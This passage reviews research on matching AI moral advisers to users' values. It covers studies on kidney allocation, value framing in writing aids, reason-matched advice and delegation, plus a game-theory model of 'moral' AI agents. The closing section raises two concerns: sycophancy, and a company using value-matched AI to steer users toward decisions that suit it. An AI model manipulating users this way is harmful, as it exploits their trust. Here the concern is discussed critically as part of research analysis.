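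Neither study shows whether people follow the advice. In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023) measured people's decisions about allocating kidneys. When participants disagreed with the AI, they changed their decisions more often if its ethical values were similar to theirs. Yet the AI with dissimilar values had the larger effect on decisions overall.

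Both results can hold if the dissimilar AI disagrees with people more often. Suppose each AI advises on 100 cases. The similar AI disagrees with the participant in 10 cases and changes the participant's decision in 4 of them, while the dissimilar AI disagrees in 40 and changes the decision in 10. The similar AI persuades people in 40 percent of disagreements and the dissimilar one in 25 percent, but the dissimilar one changes more decisions. Narayanan and colleagues also found that the similar AI's advantage came from the values its recommendations displayed, not from participants seeing it as similar. People may therefore respond to shared values without noticing them.

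### Telling users what an AI values

If shared values make people rely on an AI more, learning that its values differ from theirs might make them rely on it less. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 149 people in India and the US. Participants wrote two short texts, on subjects such as a favourite food or a request for leave, while GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time. They were not making moral decisions. The study measured reliance as the share of the final text that came from the AI.

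The researchers asked GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, such as how important family, work and religion are, and showed its answers as bar charts to three of the four groups. The charts described the AI's values but did not change the suggestions, most of which were neutral towards the values shown.

Reliance was on average 20 percent lower in the groups that saw the charts. Only the group that saw the AI's values without a comparison to their own differed reliably from the control group, with the AI's share of the text falling from 36.4 to 23.8 percent. The researchers had expected a side-by-side comparison to work better, but it did not.

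The result is weaker than it looks. The control group answered a questionnaire about their own values before writing, while the group with the reliable drop answered it afterwards, so the timing could explain part of the difference. Seeing the AI's values had no reliable effect in the two groups that, like the control group, answered the questionnaire first. The published statistics also appear to treat each person's two texts as if different people had written them, which makes the drop seem more certain than it is.

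Among people who saw the AI's values, those whose own values differed more from the AI's relied on it less. This correlation fits the idea that similarity increases reliance, but does not establish it. The analysis adjusted for participants' knowledge of AI but not for their country, and Indian participants relied on the AI far more than Americans did (44 versus 18 percent of the text).

### The same decision or the same reasons

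An adviser can match a person's decision, their reasons or both. For *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park and colleagues separated these in an experiment with 121 people in the US and UK. They illustrate the design with a parent who puts family first and must choose between a promotion and more time with the children:

| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full match | Keep the family time | Being present is how you care for your children |
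| Decision match | Keep the family time | Saying no now leaves you free for a bigger offer later |
| Reason match | Take the promotion | The extra money will help you care for your children in the long run |

Participants first completed a 21-item questionnaire, rating how much they resembled people with various values. They then read eight other everyday dilemmas, each of which set two values against each other. In one, the user must choose between attending a best friend's 30th birthday party and preparing for an important presentation at work. If a participant scored higher on caring for close others than on achievement, the researchers treated going to the party as the decision the participant's values favoured.

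GPT-5.5 wrote four replies to each dilemma in advance, one for each combination of option and value. Participants' questionnaire scores determined which three replies they saw and which adviser gave them. No model learned anything about the participants, so the experiment tests reactions to matched advice, not to a fine-tuned adviser.

After each dilemma, participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. They chose the reason-match adviser 40 percent of the time, the full-match adviser 31 percent and the decision-match adviser 29 percent. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value a view that differs from their own when it rests on values they hold.

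A simpler explanation is that participants always picked an adviser who agreed with their own decision, whatever the reasons. They never said what they themselves would do, and a questionnaire can easily mispredict that. Suppose they agreed with the decision their scores favoured 60 percent of the time and with the other one 40 percent of the time. The two advisers who recommended the favoured decision would each be chosen about 30 percent of the time, and the reason-match adviser, the only one who recommended the other decision, would be chosen 40 percent of the time. These figures are almost identical to the actual results.

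Other details support this reading. In a test of the replies, a separate group rated how different the reasons were in pairs that recommended the same option, and the average was only 3.02 out of 5. Participants may therefore have had trouble telling the full-match and decision-match advisers apart. Of the 95 participants who explained their overall favourite, 31 said it matched their own views or choices, which was the most common reason. Ten of those 31 had picked the reason-match adviser. Asking participants for their own decision, and adding a fourth adviser that matched neither their decision nor their reasons, would show whether people prefer a challenge.

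Participants may also have liked the reason-match adviser because it gave them an excuse to choose selfishly. Of the 121 participants, 107 ranked concern for others above personal success. In the four dilemmas where these values conflicted, the adviser usually recommended the self-serving option to these 107 and gave an unselfish reason for it. For instance, it told them that staying home from the party would protect the friendship because they were too worn out to be good company. Participants seemed to prefer this adviser more strongly in these dilemmas than in the other four. In the die-roll experiments, advice to lie may have given people a similar excuse.

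### From asking to acting

Participants next considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as apologising to a friend, dividing $1,000 among charities or choosing which job applicants should advance. They did not see any adviser's responses to these tasks, and they could now refuse all three advisers.

| Role of the adviser | Share of choices refusing every adviser |
|---|---|
| Consulted for advice | 12% |
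| Drafts a message for the user to check | 27% |
| Acts on the user's behalf | 38% |

Consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, so the rise in refusals from 12 to 38 percent reflects how much control people would give up. This fits the general reluctance to delegate. Drafting involved different situations, so its figure is harder to compare. People refused to let an adviser act about as often for personal messages (37 percent) as for decisions about other people (40 percent).

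People with stronger priorities among their values more often refused to have a matched AI write for them. The third of participants with the weakest priorities refused in 16 percent of their choices about drafting, compared with 41 percent for the third with the strongest, who might seem to gain most from a matched AI.

Among people who chose an adviser, the gap between the full-match and reason-match advisers shifted by 12.9 percentage points towards the full match, but no adviser was reliably ahead in the new tasks. Park and colleagues suggest that people care more about an adviser's decisions when it might act for them. The simpler explanation also fits, because without a recommendation for people to agree or disagree with, the reason-match adviser would lose its advantage and the three would end up roughly level. Their shares, estimated from the published differences, were about 37,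 32 and 31 percent.

All these tasks were hypothetical. Nobody sent an apology or gave away money, so participants had nothing at stake when they accepted or refused an adviser.

### Past choices or written instructions

A developer who wants to match an AI to its user has to find out what the user values. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared learning this from people's past choices with learning it from instructions they wrote. The 147 US adults in the experiment made financial rather than moral decisions, choosing between pairs of lotteries that could pay them money, such as a guaranteed sum or a chance of a larger one.

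After 13 such choices, participants wrote instructions telling an AI how to choose for them. They then picked whether the AI should use their past choices or these instructions in 13 new pairs. The researchers put the past choices or the instructions in the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, so even the version fitted to people's choices was not trained on them.

Fifty-nine percent chose the AI that used their past choices. The researchers later asked how accurate each version would be, and 85 percent rated the one they had chosen as at least as accurate as the other. People mostly delegated to the AI they expected to match them best, although some may have adjusted their estimates to fit their choice.

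Their expectations were often wrong. The AI given participants' past choices predicted their decisions in the new pairs 75 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the AI given their instructions. People who chose their own instructions expected them to be 7.3 percentage points more accurate than their past choices, but the instructions were 4.1 points less accurate.

The main difficulty seems to be putting preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions from the participant's 13 choices, accuracy was 74 percent. Supplying both the past choices and the participant's own instructions did not help; accuracy was 72 percent. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 66 percent of the time, even though the instructions were less accurate. GPT-5.4 followed them about half the time.

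Favouring a user's instructions over their past choices is a fault when the goal is to predict which lottery they will pick, but it may be what the user wants in a moral decision. Someone who regrets breaking promises might ask an AI to hold them to the next one, and an AI fitted to their past choices would help them break it. Ellis and Huang note that their lotteries avoid the usual reasons why people's words and actions differ, including the wish to look good. Moral decisions often involve that wish, so the advantage of fitting an AI to past choices might not carry over to them.

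### A theory of who wants a moral AI

When many people choose AI agents that suit their own values, those choices also affect everyone they deal with. Ao and Wu (2026) model this mathematically in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*. The paper is theoretical and has no data on real people or AI agents.

People in the model meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. In the numerical example, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Selfish people care only about these payoffs, so they always defect. Conditional cooperators get 3 extra points of satisfaction when both sides cooperate, so they prefer mutual cooperation (worth 6) to exploiting a cooperator (worth 5). Nobody can see which type another person is.

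Each person uses an AI agent, and the other player can see which kind. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect. The argument then has five steps:

1. Without a moral AI, a conditional cooperator cooperates only if the other player is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. When fewer than half of people are conditional cooperators, everyone defects and earns 1.
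2. A moral AI makes a person's cooperation certain. Conditional cooperators who see it cooperate in return, but selfish people take advantage of it.
3. If everyone else is defecting, a conditional cooperator who switches to the moral AI gains 5 points against another conditional cooperator (6 instead of 1) and loses 1 against a selfish person (0 instead of 1). Switching is worthwhile if 5 × share of conditional cooperators > 1 × share of selfish people, which means that conditional cooperators make up more than one sixth of the population. Selfish people never switch, because they would lose the chance to defect.
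4. Once some people use the moral AI, selfish people earn more than conditional cooperators do, because they exploit its users.
5. Ao and Wu assume that the type that earns more becomes more common over time. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls to one sixth, where nobody wants the moral AI any longer.

The table follows a population through this decline. The figures come from the published formulas, and earnings leave out the extra satisfaction:

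| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using the moral AI | Their average earnings | Selfish people's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without the moral AI, everyone in a population with 30 percent conditional cooperators would have defected and earned the same, so the share of conditional cooperators would not have fallen. The moral AI produces some cooperation for a while, but leaves fewer people who want to cooperate.

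Ao and Wu also relax some of these assumptions. If players can see the other person's choice of AI only half the time, people stop using the moral AI once conditional cooperators fall to a third of the population instead of a sixth, so the decline ends earlier and leaves more of them. If people can refuse to deal with anyone who uses an unconstrained AI, everyone may adopt the moral one. Selfish people and conditional cooperators then both earn 3, and the pressure against conditional cooperators disappears. In other possible outcomes, selfish people still do better.

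The ability to refuse matters because people often choose whom they deal with, and a reputation for cheating can drive partners away. The model's moral AI is also unusually easy to exploit because it cooperates whatever the other side does, whereas the moral version of GPT-4o that Lu and colleagues trained rarely cooperated after a defection. The model's least certain assumption is that moral preferences spread according to how much people earn. Parents, schools and laws also shape those preferences, which the model omits.

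### Arguments for and against matching

The best argument for matching is autonomy. The philosophers' objection to moral deference applies less to users who accept advice for reasons they already hold. Matching could also protect minority views, because an unmatched model may push everyone towards the majority's answer, as the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues suggests. Gao and colleagues cite similar concerns about writing assistants, whose suggestions tend to make texts from other cultures more Western.

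Trust is a weaker argument for matching. People say they trust an AI more when its values are similar to theirs, but that trust helps them only if the AI's advice is good. Similar values don't make an AI better informed about the situation or more careful in thinking it through.

The main argument against matching is that people will hear what they already think, which carries the same risks as sycophancy. But matching doesn't have to do this, because the same value can support opposite decisions. An adviser could ask what the user is inclined to do, then make the best case for the alternative in terms the user accepts. It is unclear whether people would choose such an adviser, because the results of *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* have other possible explanations.

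GPT-5.5 could argue for either option from either value, and readers in a separate test nearly always recognised the value it was supposed to appeal to. A company could therefore match an AI to its users' values and still steer them towards whichever decision suits the company. In the kidney experiment, people who disagreed with an AI deferred to it more often when its values resembled theirs, so matching might make this steering more effective.

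Autonomy also matters less when the decision harms someone else. A seller who values personal success above loyalty would get advice that appeals to success, and the uncle would have no say in that. Matching is easier to defend for a choice between painting and an office job, which mostly affects the person making it. When a user is deciding whether to break a promise, the adviser should at least explain how the decision would affect the other person, even if the user's questionnaire answers give that little weight.
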